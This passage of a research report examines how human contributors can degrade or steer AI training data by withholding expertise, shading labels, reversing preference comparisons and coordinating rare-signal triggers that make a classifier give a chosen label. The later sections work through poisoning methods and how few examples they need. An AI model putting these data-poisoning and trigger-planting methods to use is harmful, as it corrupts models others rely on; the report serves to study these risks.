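| Using AI tools that the company hasn't approved | None, unless the company trains on records from its approved tools |
| Refusing to use AI tools | Fewer corrections and conversations for the company to learn from |
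| Tampering with performance reviews or metrics to make AI look bad | Misleads managers, but affects a model only if someone trains it on those records |
| Deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad | Could teach a model bad habits if the company trains it on that work |

Of these behaviours, only deliberately poor work closely resembles falsifying training data, and even then the employee is trying to influence managers' opinion of AI. Neither Angelo nor the South African news site TechCentral, in *AI sabotage in the workplace is real* (2026), reports how many people admitted to each behaviour, so we can't use the 29% to estimate, even roughly, how many did deliberately poor work.

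TechCentral points out that much of this "sabotage" overlaps with what the industry calls shadow AI, where employees use ChatGPT or a similar tool because the approved one is slower, less capable or not yet available. These employees may well be their company's keenest AI users. TechCentral also notes that Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, commissioned the survey. Writer therefore has an interest in persuading executives that staff who use other tools are undermining them.

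Fear of losing their jobs was one of several reasons employees in the survey gave for sabotage. Of those who admitted to it, 30% said they were afraid that AI would take their job, which is about 9% of all employees surveyed. Nearly as many, 28%, mentioned security risks, and 26% blamed a poorly executed company strategy.

### AI-written answers and careless clicking

Contractors who present an AI system's work as their own are easier to document, because data companies dismiss people for it. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of them said contractors had been dismissed for this. One contractor said it happened "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, told him its contracts forbid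 using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Counting dismissals wouldn't show that either. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work, so they probably miss contractors who edit carefully and may accuse some who naturally write in that style. According to one internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers are not to use AI-detection software because it isn't reliable.

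In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and made up of low-paid general workers, at a time when few platforms had rules about chatbots. Today's experts earn more and risk losing their contracts, but they also have much better models to copy from, so their rate could be higher or lower.

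Using AI in this way deceives the buyer, but it is usually closer to what Roy called goldbricking on the factory floor than to an attempt to damage a model. The contractor wants her answer to pass review, so she has a strong reason to submit something good. One contractor who admitted to using AI told Cox that they found no joy in the work and turned to AI because they needed a boost.

A buyer who pays for expert knowledge doesn't get it when the expert submits a chatbot's answer. Suppose a lawyer is asked to explain whether a contract clause is dangerous, and she pastes in a chatbot's answer. The answer may be correct and well organised, yet contain only what an existing model could already produce. Her own test for such clauses, perhaps learned from a lawsuit her client lost, never reaches the dataset. She has in effect withheld her expertise and misrepresented who wrote the answer.

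In a milder case, the lawyer has a chatbot draft the answer and then spends half an hour correcting it. The result could contain as much of her judgment as an answer she wrote from scratch. Mercor's contract terms would still prohibit this, so a contributor could break the rules without withholding expertise.

Some workers on labelling platforms click through tasks without reading them, or type anything that will get them paid. Researchers usually call this spam, and it was a problem long before chatbots. For *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh asked workers to rate Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. Nearly half of the written suggestions were useless. After the researchers added questions with checkable answers, such as how many references an article had, the share of useless responses fell to about 3%.

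The size of that drop suggests that spam has no fixed rate. The rate depends a lot on whether workers can earn the same money without effort, since spammers want the payment and need not have anything against the model. Expert projects make spamming harder by selecting their contributors and having other people review the answers, but someone who only has to pick the better of two outputs can still do it with a single click.

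### Is there a confirmed case of deliberate sabotage?

None of these surveys and reports contains a confirmed case of a paid expert deliberately corrupting training data. The closest is an account from a fourth contractor who spoke to Cox and had worked on models for several AI companies. This contractor claimed to either choose between outputs at random or deliberately pick the worst one to sabotage the training, but wasn't sure how much difference it made because hundreds of other people were rating outputs too.

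The claim comes from one anonymous person, and Cox's article includes nothing to confirm it, such as the contractor's ratings or a statement from a company that discovered them. If the claim is true, deliberately picking the worst output was a crude form of poisoning.

Insiders have sabotaged AI training in other ways. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. According to the company's statement, he interfered with the training runs rather than supplying false labels or examples. The case shows that someone with access and a grievance may sabotage training, and that a company will sometimes disclose it publicly.

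A contributor's sabotage would be harder to recognise, because experts often disagree honestly about which of two answers is better. Suppose honest contributors side with the majority in 75% of comparisons. A saboteur who reverses one choice in ten would side with the majority 70% of the time. Over 200 comparisons, about 6% of honest contributors would side with the majority that rarely by chance, or roughly 60 people on a project of 1,000.

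Even if a company noticed her, it might never learn what she had been doing. It can remove a contractor for poor work without finding out why the work was poor, and it has little to gain from telling customers that someone tampered with its data. The contractor who used AI showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. A letter that mentioned "quality" might go to someone who picked the worst answers on purpose or to someone who was just tired.

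## What a model fails to learn when experts leave things out

The claims examiner's omissions leave no errors in her files for a reviewer to find, unlike the wrong choices of a contractor who deliberately picks the worst answers. A model trained on her files still produces an answer for every claim, including kinds of claim the files never covered.

What goes wrong depends on what the expert leaves out. She can hide whole cases, such as the unusual claims she handles best. She can hand over the cases but omit the cue she used to decide them. She can remove her mistakes from the record, which also removes how she corrected them. Or she can give her conclusions without the steps and reasons that led to them.

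### Missing cases

Suppose the examiner's last 1,000 claims were 950 routine ones and 50 exceptions, in which something unusual made the standard answer wrong. She hides 40 of the exceptions, and the insurer trains a model on the other 960 claims. Training reduces the model's average error across those claims, and exceptions now make up about 1% of them instead of 5%, so the model could get every exception wrong and still score about 99%. Unless the ten remaining exceptions share an obvious pattern, the model will treat most exceptions as routine claims.

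A model might get 98% of routine claims right but only 20% of exceptions. The insurer will probably test it on files from the examiner who supplied its training data, and those files contain just as few exceptions as the training data.

| | Routine claims right | Exceptions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with the examiner's mix of claims | 931 of 950 | 2 of 10 | 933 of 960 (97.2%) |
| Real claims | 931 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 941 of 1,000 (94.1%) |

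The error rate more than doubles, from 2.8% to 5.9%. Of the 59 errors on real claims, 40 involve exceptions. If a mishandled exception costs the insurer ten times as much as a routine error, exceptions account for about 95% of the total cost of these errors.

If a faulty disk had instead destroyed 40 files at random, on average only two of them would have been exceptions, and exceptions would still make up 5% of the rest. The insurer's estimate of how common exceptions are would be slightly less precise. Its margin of error would rise from 1.35 percentage points with all 1,000 files to 1.38 with 960. Losing half the files at random would widen the margin only to 1.9 points.

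When files are lost at random, the remaining ones still resemble the whole. The examiner chose the 40 files she withheld because of what was in them. From the files she handed over, a statistician would estimate that 1% of claims are exceptions, give or take 0.6 percentage points. The true figure of 5% is far outside that range. If she kept hiding the same share of exceptions, collecting more files from her would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 1%.

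This bias also affects the model's answers. Suppose all 50 exceptions are claims that arrived after the deadline, which the examiner paid because the customer had been in hospital. The routine claims include another 50 late ones, which she denied. Half of all late claims deserve payment, but she paid only 10 of the 60 in the data she hands over. If the files don't mention the hospital stays, the model will learn that late claims usually fail.

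She would do less damage by withholding every late claim, whether she paid it or not. The model might then handle late claims badly, but a reviewer could see that the dataset contained none. The examples of other claims would still be representative.

### Missing cues

The examiner who left consecutive invoice numbers out of her guide might still apply the label "investigate" to every claim that has them, without ever explaining why. A model that reads one claim at a time can't find the pattern, because it only appears when someone compares several claims. The model will instead learn to rely on anything else in the files that tends to go with her "investigate" labels.

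Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims have these invoices, and 90 of those 100 come from the harbour district, where the fraudsters work. Another 45 harbour claims are honest. A model that learned only to flag every harbour claim for investigation would match the examiner's decisions on 94.5% of claims.

The fraudsters then move away from the harbour. Among the next 1,000 claims, 100 again have suspicious invoices, but only 10 of those come from the harbour. The model catches these 10, misses the other 90 and sends 45 honest customers to the investigators. It is now right on 86.5% of claims, while an insurer that paid every claim would be right on 90%.

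Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified it as a basic problem in imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. It can happen even if the expert hides nothing. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that in the 2019 paper's setting, the model receives all the information the expert had, but nothing indicates which parts of it caused her actions. If the expert also removes the real cue, the model has only false cues to learn from.

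*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl and reach to one side of it. This works in every training example but fails once someone puts the bowl away.

Sometimes the false cue is the expert's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. An examiner waiting for a document today will usually still be waiting tomorrow, so a model that repeats yesterday's action will match her record on most days. It will be wrong on the day the document arrives, when she would stop waiting and act on it.

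More data doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study in which models learned the goals of three robot tasks from people's preference comparisons. Causal confusion occurred even with many comparisons. The models needed less data when people gave demonstrations designed to teach, but every method of collecting preferences in the study was prone to causal confusion.

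One remedy is to record what the expert pays attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look to train models that rely less on irrelevant details. This works best with a cooperative expert. If the examiner remembers the invoice numbers, or compares them on paper, a gaze tracker won't record the comparison.

### Missing recoveries

Now suppose the insurer wants an AI agent to handle claims from start to finish, which takes twenty steps. The examiner sometimes makes a mistake. She might write to the wrong garage, notice two days later and correct the error. If she deletes these episodes, perhaps only out of embarrassment, the agent learns from records in which nothing goes wrong.

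The agent will still make mistakes of its own. After the first one, it is in a situation that her examples don't cover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and this can take it even further from anything she showed. Ross and Bagnell analysed this effect in 2010. In the version given in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model picks a different action with probability ε. Over a task of H steps, the model then does worse than the expert by at most roughly

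min(H, εH²).

The square arises because a single error can ruin every later step. The chance that the first error happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the model never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the chance by the number of steps lost, then summing over every t, gives the expected number of lost steps, shown in the right-hand column below for a model with a 1% error rate.

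| Steps in the task | Average steps lost if the model recovers at once | Average steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 |

Without recoveries, doubling the task from 20 to 40 steps almost quadruples the loss. The examiner could therefore do a lot of harm by leaving out a few episodes that made her look careless.

The right-hand column is a worst case, though. An agent that writes to the wrong garage may not need a demonstration to recover, since an ordinary language model's training data includes plenty of emails in which people apologise and correct themselves. Demonstrations are harder to replace when recovery depends on inside knowledge, such as which garage will quietly return a misdirected file.

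Developers can also let the agent make mistakes and then ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it got into, as the DAgger algorithm does. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case this is no better than copying the original examples. The method should help more with claims handling, where people can usually correct a mistake, but the same examiner gives the answers and can hold back again.

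### Missing steps and reasons

An expert can also share her decisions but leave out how she reached them. The insurer might receive a thousand claims marked "pay" or "deny" and a guide that skips the checks behind those decisions. A language model that works from this guide can fill the gap with whatever step usually appears in similar texts, so the result may look complete.

Agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, are a good way to measure the effect of leaving out expert knowledge, because researchers can add or remove text without retraining the model. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills written by experts. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

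The gain from skills was almost 29 percentage points in natural science, but less than 10 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields whose specialised procedures are rare in the text that models learn from. In a separate test, three of the agents had to write their own skills before starting work. They did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, partly because some of what they wrote was wrong.

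*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of an expert's text matter. The researchers had six models rewrite expert skills thirty times in a row. The models were told to find problems and improve the text, but they had no way to test the result. Each model also wrote ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. The researchers split the expert's text into small items, such as a single instruction or command, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item.

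Of the items that appeared in all ten, 84% survived the rewriting, compared with 23% of those that appeared in none. The models mostly kept what they could have written themselves and lost what only the expert had supplied. Another language model judged whether each item had survived, but a second judge found a similar difference on a sample of 20 tasks.

Pass rates on SkillsBench fell by 7 points after one rewrite of the skills and by almost 15 after thirty. When Guo and colleagues restored the lost items that no model-written skill contained, agents recovered most of the drop in pass rate. Restoring the other lost items recovered about half as much. On a set of medical calculations, models answered 78.7% correctly with the rewritten skills and 81.1% with no skill.

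None of the models was trying to hide anything, but we can still learn from the experiment about people who do. If the examiner's guide explains how to read a policy and when to ask for photographs, a good model could probably have written most of it. The examiner could remove much of the guide's value by leaving out a few lines about invoice numbers, while hiding a textbook exception would do the insurer very little harm.

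*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) suggests that missing knowledge may matter less than a sound procedure. By its count, 65.7% of the ways skills helped involved keeping the agent on such a procedure, and only 4.5% involved supplying knowledge it lacked. If that is right, a guide without the examiner's secrets could still be useful as long as its steps were in a sensible order.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. "Compare the invoice numbers before you approve a repair" is a step in a procedure, but the model might never have written it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* could count it as procedure, while Guo and colleagues would count it as the expert's own contribution. The skills in *Demystifying Agent Skills* also raised success only from 59.1% to 61.9%, so they may have contained less expertise.

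### colleague.skill and the anti-distillation tool

In 2026, office workers in China began discussing whether an employer could replace them with a skill file. A project called colleague.skill had appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on March 30, according to China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it in under four hours. The South China Morning Post reports that he told a Chinese news outlet he wanted to save people from repetitive work.

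colleague.skill is a GitHub project that uses a language model to describe how someone works and communicates, based on chat messages, emails and work documents that a user supplies. It puts the two descriptions in separate documents, which an AI agent can use together or individually. People soon began to call this "distilling" a colleague. The project gained more than 6,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in five days, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026). People then joked about workers who had uploaded their skills and cleared their desks.

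It isn't clear how well a distilled colleague does the job. With a former employee's consent, a gaming media company in Shandong made a copy of him that could answer routine questions, prepare slides and send calendar invitations. A source at the company told China Services Info that the copy wasn't as smart as he was. The World of Chinese reports that developers who built an imitation of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known education adviser who had died that March, put the likeness at only 50 to 60 percent. That figure is their own impression. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the project, describes what the software produces and how users can correct it, but doesn't claim that the skills improve anyone's work.

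Within about a week, kokimemo had released a tool for resisting this. In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo says that companies are demanding employees' hard-won knowledge in order to make them replaceable. An employee gives the tool a skill file that she has to hand in. It estimates how replaceable each part makes her and swaps her most valuable knowledge for text that is "technically correct yet utterly useless". She gives the company this version and keeps the original. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global, the tool attracted over 4 million views, and another tool helps workers hand over standard procedures while keeping back their critical judgment.

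In this report's terms, the employee is withholding, since the replacement text is supposed to be true. But that text makes the omission harder to see. Her manager might ask about a missing chapter in a guide but accept a vague one.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well an agent works with a file the tool has processed. kokimemo offers three settings that supposedly keep about 80, 60 or 40 percent of the employee's core knowledge, but gives no evidence for these numbers. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different countermeasure and measures how much it changes the resulting skill file. That measurement doesn't show whether an agent would do the job worse.

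The experiments by Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring this effect. Their models lost expert knowledge only as a side effect of trying to improve the text, but pass rates fell by 15 points. A tool that looks for the most valuable passages might do more damage per line, but it might also pick the wrong passages. It has to infer what makes an employee hard to replace, and she may be proud of things that any good model could already write.

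A rewrite can also do unintended harm. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that having a skill at all made more difference than how the skill presented its content. But it warns that even a careful rewrite can lose useful features of the original, such as the order of the instructions or a short, well-placed reminder.

The employer may not need the file. If it has kept her emails and chats, it can make another skill from those. To prevent this, she would also have to keep her best knowledge out of her daily work, including her conversations with the company's AI assistant. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that where people organise their work through such assistants, withholding knowledge may mean giving up the tools they need to do their work.

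### When many people withdraw their data

The examiner can do damage alone because few others know what she knows. If a system learns from millions of people, one person who stops contributing makes almost no difference. Withholding data then works only if people organise to do it together, which researchers call a data strike.

In 2019, Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such data strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on other people's choices. They concluded that the strikes could be effective but that organisers would face difficult trade-offs. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) mentions a related proposal by Vincent and Hecht for "conscious data contribution", in which people choose who benefits from their data, for instance by giving it to a competitor.

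The difference between random and selective loss also applies to strikes. If the strikers are a cross-section of a film site's users, its recommendations become less precise for everyone. If they are mostly horror fans, the site may become useless for recommending horror films but hardly change for other genres. A small group with unusual knowledge could therefore have more influence than a much larger group of typical users.

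In May 2024, some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages after the site announced a partnership with OpenAI. The site suspended some of these users and restored answers, so the protest couldn't show what a model would lose if contributors managed to withdraw their work.

The experts had acted too late, because the answers had been public for years and a developer who had already copied them didn't need the site's version. Even deleting the developer's copies wouldn't remove what a trained model had learned from them. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that the developer would have to retrain the model, which is expensive and requires a clean copy of all the other data. Approximate methods for removing what a model has learned can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to verify that they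 worked.

Contributors have more power over what they haven't written yet. If the first programmers to work out how to use a new piece of software keep their solutions to themselves, an AI developer has no old copy to use instead. It can still pay someone to solve the same problems again, or let a model try things until the code runs. The examiner's knowledge of local fraud would be harder to replace, because there is no similar test of whether a model has got it right.

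## What a model learns when contributors shade their answers

An examiner might mark simple water-damage claims "investigate" so that work keeps coming to her department. Every file still has a label, so the data has no gaps, but a model trained on the files learns to favor her department's interests along with learning her skill. Some people shade their answers for unselfish reasons, such as wanting an AI system to treat others well.

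### Teaching an AI to be fair

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they would make more money by accepting any offer above zero.

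In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session with more money at stake. This group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6.

These participants may only have been trying to get better offers for themselves. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 335 people and told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group did.

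Being fair cost participants very little, however. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and less than a cent on average. The training groups also saw a webcam icon and a reminder about AI training in every round, which may have helped them guess what the experiment was about.

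*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people back for another session and told them their responses would not be used for training this time. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved differently, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. If that is right, a company that tells its staff it is recording them for AI training can't be sure their ordinary behaviour will return when the recording stops.

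A fairly small change in people's choices can change what a model does. Suppose players normally accept 80% of $3 offers and 90% of $4 offers. An AI trained to make offers that let it keep as much money as possible would offer $3, because it would keep $5.60 on average (80% of the remaining $7), compared with $5.40 if it offered $4 (90% of $6). If players accept only 60% of $3 offers during training, the AI would keep only $4.20 on average by offering $3, so it learns to offer $4. The players might be pleased with this, but a developer who wanted to know how people normally behave would have the wrong answer.

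It is less clear that people do this on purpose. TRIADS, the WashU data science institute that funded the research, reports that results were similar when participants were told that nobody in the study would ever face the AI. In that case, rejecting an unfair offer benefits no one in the study. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested to WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

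*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role: participants trained it to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make later. Those who expected to make the proposals themselves stood to gain by accepting low offers, because they would earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept their own low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

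That fits an earlier finding from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, in which 306 people responded to 20 offers and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking accepted more of them. But the 2025 result doesn't rule out deliberate choice, because someone who wants AI systems to insist on fair treatment would also reject low offers after careful thought.

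An examiner who acts on a feeling isn't trying to steer the model, so her answers may not strictly count as distortion, but they can still mislead the insurer. Suppose she knows that an AI will copy her, and this leads her to pay a late claim she would normally deny. The model then learns a more generous rule than the one she applies in her daily work.

### One exaggerated estimate

Other contributors calculate how far to shade their answers. Five examiners estimate the repair bill for the same flooded kitchen, in thousands of dollars, and the insurer uses the average as the correct answer. They believe the bill will be 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12, so honest reports would average 11. One examiner who believes it will be 12 wants the average to match her estimate, so she reports 17. The five reports now add up to 60, and the average is 12.

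If the insurer used the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, the result would still be 11. Her own estimate is higher, but she can't move the median towards it, because any report above 11 leaves the median unchanged. A very low report would pull it down to 10, further from what she believes. The same argument works in reverse for the examiners who believe 10, and the one who believes 11 already has the result she wants.

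A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed median rules in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). These rules are strategyproof if each person has a favourite outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it.

When the reports are averaged, all five examiners have a reason to exaggerate once they expect the others to. If the form accepts any number from 0 to 20, they could report 0, 0, 15, 20 and 20. The average is 11 again, but none of the reports is honest. An insurer that wanted the model to learn how uncertain repair costs are would conclude that its examiners disagree widely.

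The choice between average and median also arises in training, even when nobody calculates either. A model given five different labels for the same file will learn to predict their average if training minimises squared error, and their median if it minimises absolute error. In *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (2010), Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia showed that, under mild assumptions, absolute error gives contributors no reason to lie if each of them cares about the prediction for only one data point. An examiner protecting her department's workload cares about thousands of files, so the guarantee does not generally extend to her.

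The median can also discard useful information when contributors are honest. Perhaps the fifth examiner reports 17 because she noticed rot behind the cupboards that the others missed. The median is still 11, so what she noticed has no effect on the result. That is a serious drawback for a developer that pays experts partly for what most people don't know.

### Reversed preferences

In a preference comparison, a contributor can't exaggerate a number. If she lies, she reverses her choice.

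Suppose contributors honestly prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and someone reverses a share r of the choices, regardless of what each choice was. A recorded vote for A is then either an honest vote for A that nobody reversed or a vote for B that somebody did:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

The reward model converts a preference of p into a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the two scores, which is the formula from the first section solved for the gap. The table starts from an honest preference of 80%.

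| Share of choices reversed | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap | How often the assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 35% | −0.62 | 22% |

A smaller gap matters even if A still has the higher score, as the last column shows. During training, developers often penalise an assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so a smaller gap in reward changes it less. The example assumes the assistant initially gave A and B equally often, and the penalty is set so that a gap of g multiplies the odds of A by e^(2g).

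Reversals of this kind change the ranking only if they affect more than half the choices. Even in a project with 1,000 contributors, only a few may know anything about a particular topic, and those few could reverse most of the choices about it. For example, 40 out of 10,000 comparisons might concern flood exclusions, with four specialists making ten each. If three of them reverse every choice, they change only 0.3% of the dataset but 75% of the comparisons on that topic. This would hardly affect a test of the reward model's overall accuracy.

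The other 9,960 comparisons might limit the damage. For example, they could train the reward model to give higher scores to answers that quote the policy correctly, which would also favour the better answers about floods. This helps less when the right answer depends on something only the specialists know.

### Choosing which comparisons to reverse

A contributor who understands how the developer combines the choices can have more influence while reversing fewer of them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that standard training on preferences implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option does well if it beats many other options, including weak ones.

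Five examiners each compare three draft letters, A, B and C, in every possible pair, which makes 15 choices in total. Three examiners rank the letters A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none.

The two examiners who prefer B now choose C over A, although they think C is the worst letter. This reduces A's wins to six, while B still has seven, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Three of the five examiners still choose A over B. The other two reverse only two of the 15 choices, about 13%, and neither involves B.

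Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly analyse newer methods for groups whose members want different things. These methods estimate a separate reward function for each contributor and then combine them. One of the paper's examples has two contributors and two possible answers. If the answers were letters to a customer, the first contributor might care only about plain wording and the second only about legal detail. Letter A would score 0.5 on both, while Letter B would score 0.75 for plain wording and zero for legal detail.

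| What the first examiner reports | Letter | First examiner's reported score | Second examiner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The truth | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| That she dislikes legal detail | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| That she dislikes legal detail | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Her lie makes the system choose B, which gives her 0.75 instead of 0.5 and gives her colleague nothing. To tell this lie through comparisons, she would choose the less detailed letter whenever two were equally plain. A reviewer could easily mistake this for an honest preference.

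The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic contributor can make the result almost worthless for everyone else, however many others there are. In the proof's example, the others each have a weak preference, and the liar claims one as strong as all of theirs combined.

A contributor could outweigh several others just by being unusually consistent, because the formula usually used treats consistency as strength of preference. Someone who chooses B over A 99% of the time has a reward gap of about 4.6 in favour of B, while someone who chooses A 60% of the time has a gap of about 0.4 in favour of A. If the developer adds up their separate scores, the first contributor outweighs eleven people like the second.

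An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, so from the same twelve people it would learn a 55% preference for A, the option the eleven prefer. Estimating each person's preferences separately can protect a minority with strong feelings, but it also gives more influence to someone who pretends to have them.

### The price of making lies useless

A training method is strategyproof if no contributor can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee contributors the result they want most overall. In the worst case, any such method with k contributors achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

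The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, the outcome must always be one particular voter's favourite. A method that uses chance could also pick that voter at random, or decide between two options fixed in advance, but the limit still applies.

For example, the insurer could always follow the first of its five examiners. She values letter A at 1 and letter B at 0.99, while each of the other four values A at 0 and B at 1. The insurer uses letter A, with a total value of 1, although B would have been worth 4.99. No examiner has a reason to lie, but the insurer gets only about a fifth of the possible value. It also pays four examiners whose opinions have no effect.

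The loss would be much smaller if the examiners largely agreed. The paper also shows that a version of the median can avoid this limit under stronger assumptions. The method works in four steps:

1. It estimates from each contributor's choices how much she values each feature of an answer, such as plain wording or legal detail.
2. It calculates a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. It takes the median across contributors, one feature at a time, for every combination of plausible values.
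4. It chooses the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable of these medians.

A contributor could still gain a little by lying, because the method estimates her preferences from a limited number of choices. The most she can gain is proportional to √(d/n), apart from a small logarithmic term, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons per person would roughly halve that maximum, as long as they covered a similar range of answers.

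If everyone is truthful, the gap between the result and the best possible one has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as the number of contributors grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows with the number of contributors unless each one also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of contributors would require about four times as many comparisons from each just to keep the second part constant, which would be a lot to ask of specialists.

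The assumptions are also demanding. The developer has to know in advance which features matter, each contributor's score has to be a weighted sum of them, and the model has to be able to adjust every feature independently. Real answers often involve trade-offs between features, as when a letter to a customer can't explain every clause and still fit on half a page. In the example with two letters, the insurer couldn't choose plain wording and legal detail separately, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

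Payment rules can also encourage honesty, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think they are often impractical. They may be more practical for expert data, since the developer already pays its contributors. But the payment would have to be worth more to the examiner than the influence she gives up by telling the truth, and she may care more about her future workload than about a bonus.

### Groups that steer together

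If only one of the examiners who preferred letter B had reversed her choice between A and C, A and B would have tied, so more than one of them had to do it for B to win. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a coordinated group has to be to steer a model in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*.

Suppose a company trains a classifier, a model that assigns labels, on data from many people, and a group controls a share α of this data. The group's members agree on a signal that rarely occurs otherwise, add it to their own examples and give them all the same label. If the plan works, anyone who later adds the signal to their data will get that label.

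For a classifier that fits the data perfectly, the success rate S, meaning the share of people who get the chosen label when they add the signal, is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ.

Here, ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly those other examples favour a different label, and is at most 1. A 2024 revision of the paper corrected how the result changes when the classifier is imperfect.

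The classifier learns what the signal means from the examples that contain it. If the signal is rare, most of those examples come from the group, even if the group is small compared with the whole dataset.

Suppose a job platform trains on 25,000 résumés, the group wants a success rate of 90%, and Δ is at its maximum of 1. If the signal appears in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés, the group needs about 0.1% of the data, or 25 résumés. If it appears in one in 100, the group needs about 9%, or nearly 2,300.

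Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten IT skills a person had. As a signal, they inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words. When the simulated group could change the skill labels as well as insert the dash, it controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

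Freelancers may not be able to choose their own labels, so in a second test the group added the dash only to résumés that already had the desired skill. The model included the skill in its predictions once about 10% of those résumés contained the dash, but it didn't reliably rank the skill first. That 10% was around 1% of all résumés for database administrators and 5% for software developers.

Two other findings are awkward for developers. Training the model for longer made it easier to steer, because it learned the signal more thoroughly. Adding random labels also helped the group, because it weakened the other evidence about which label was right. Contractors who label carelessly might therefore make it easier for an organised group to influence the result.

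Experts who write training data may be in a better position than the freelancers to distort a model, because they often write both the question and the answer. On a project where 1,000 contributors each supply the same amount, five people control 0.5% of the data. One very productive contributor might supply that much alone. The experiment used a simple classification task, so the same percentages may not apply to a chat assistant.

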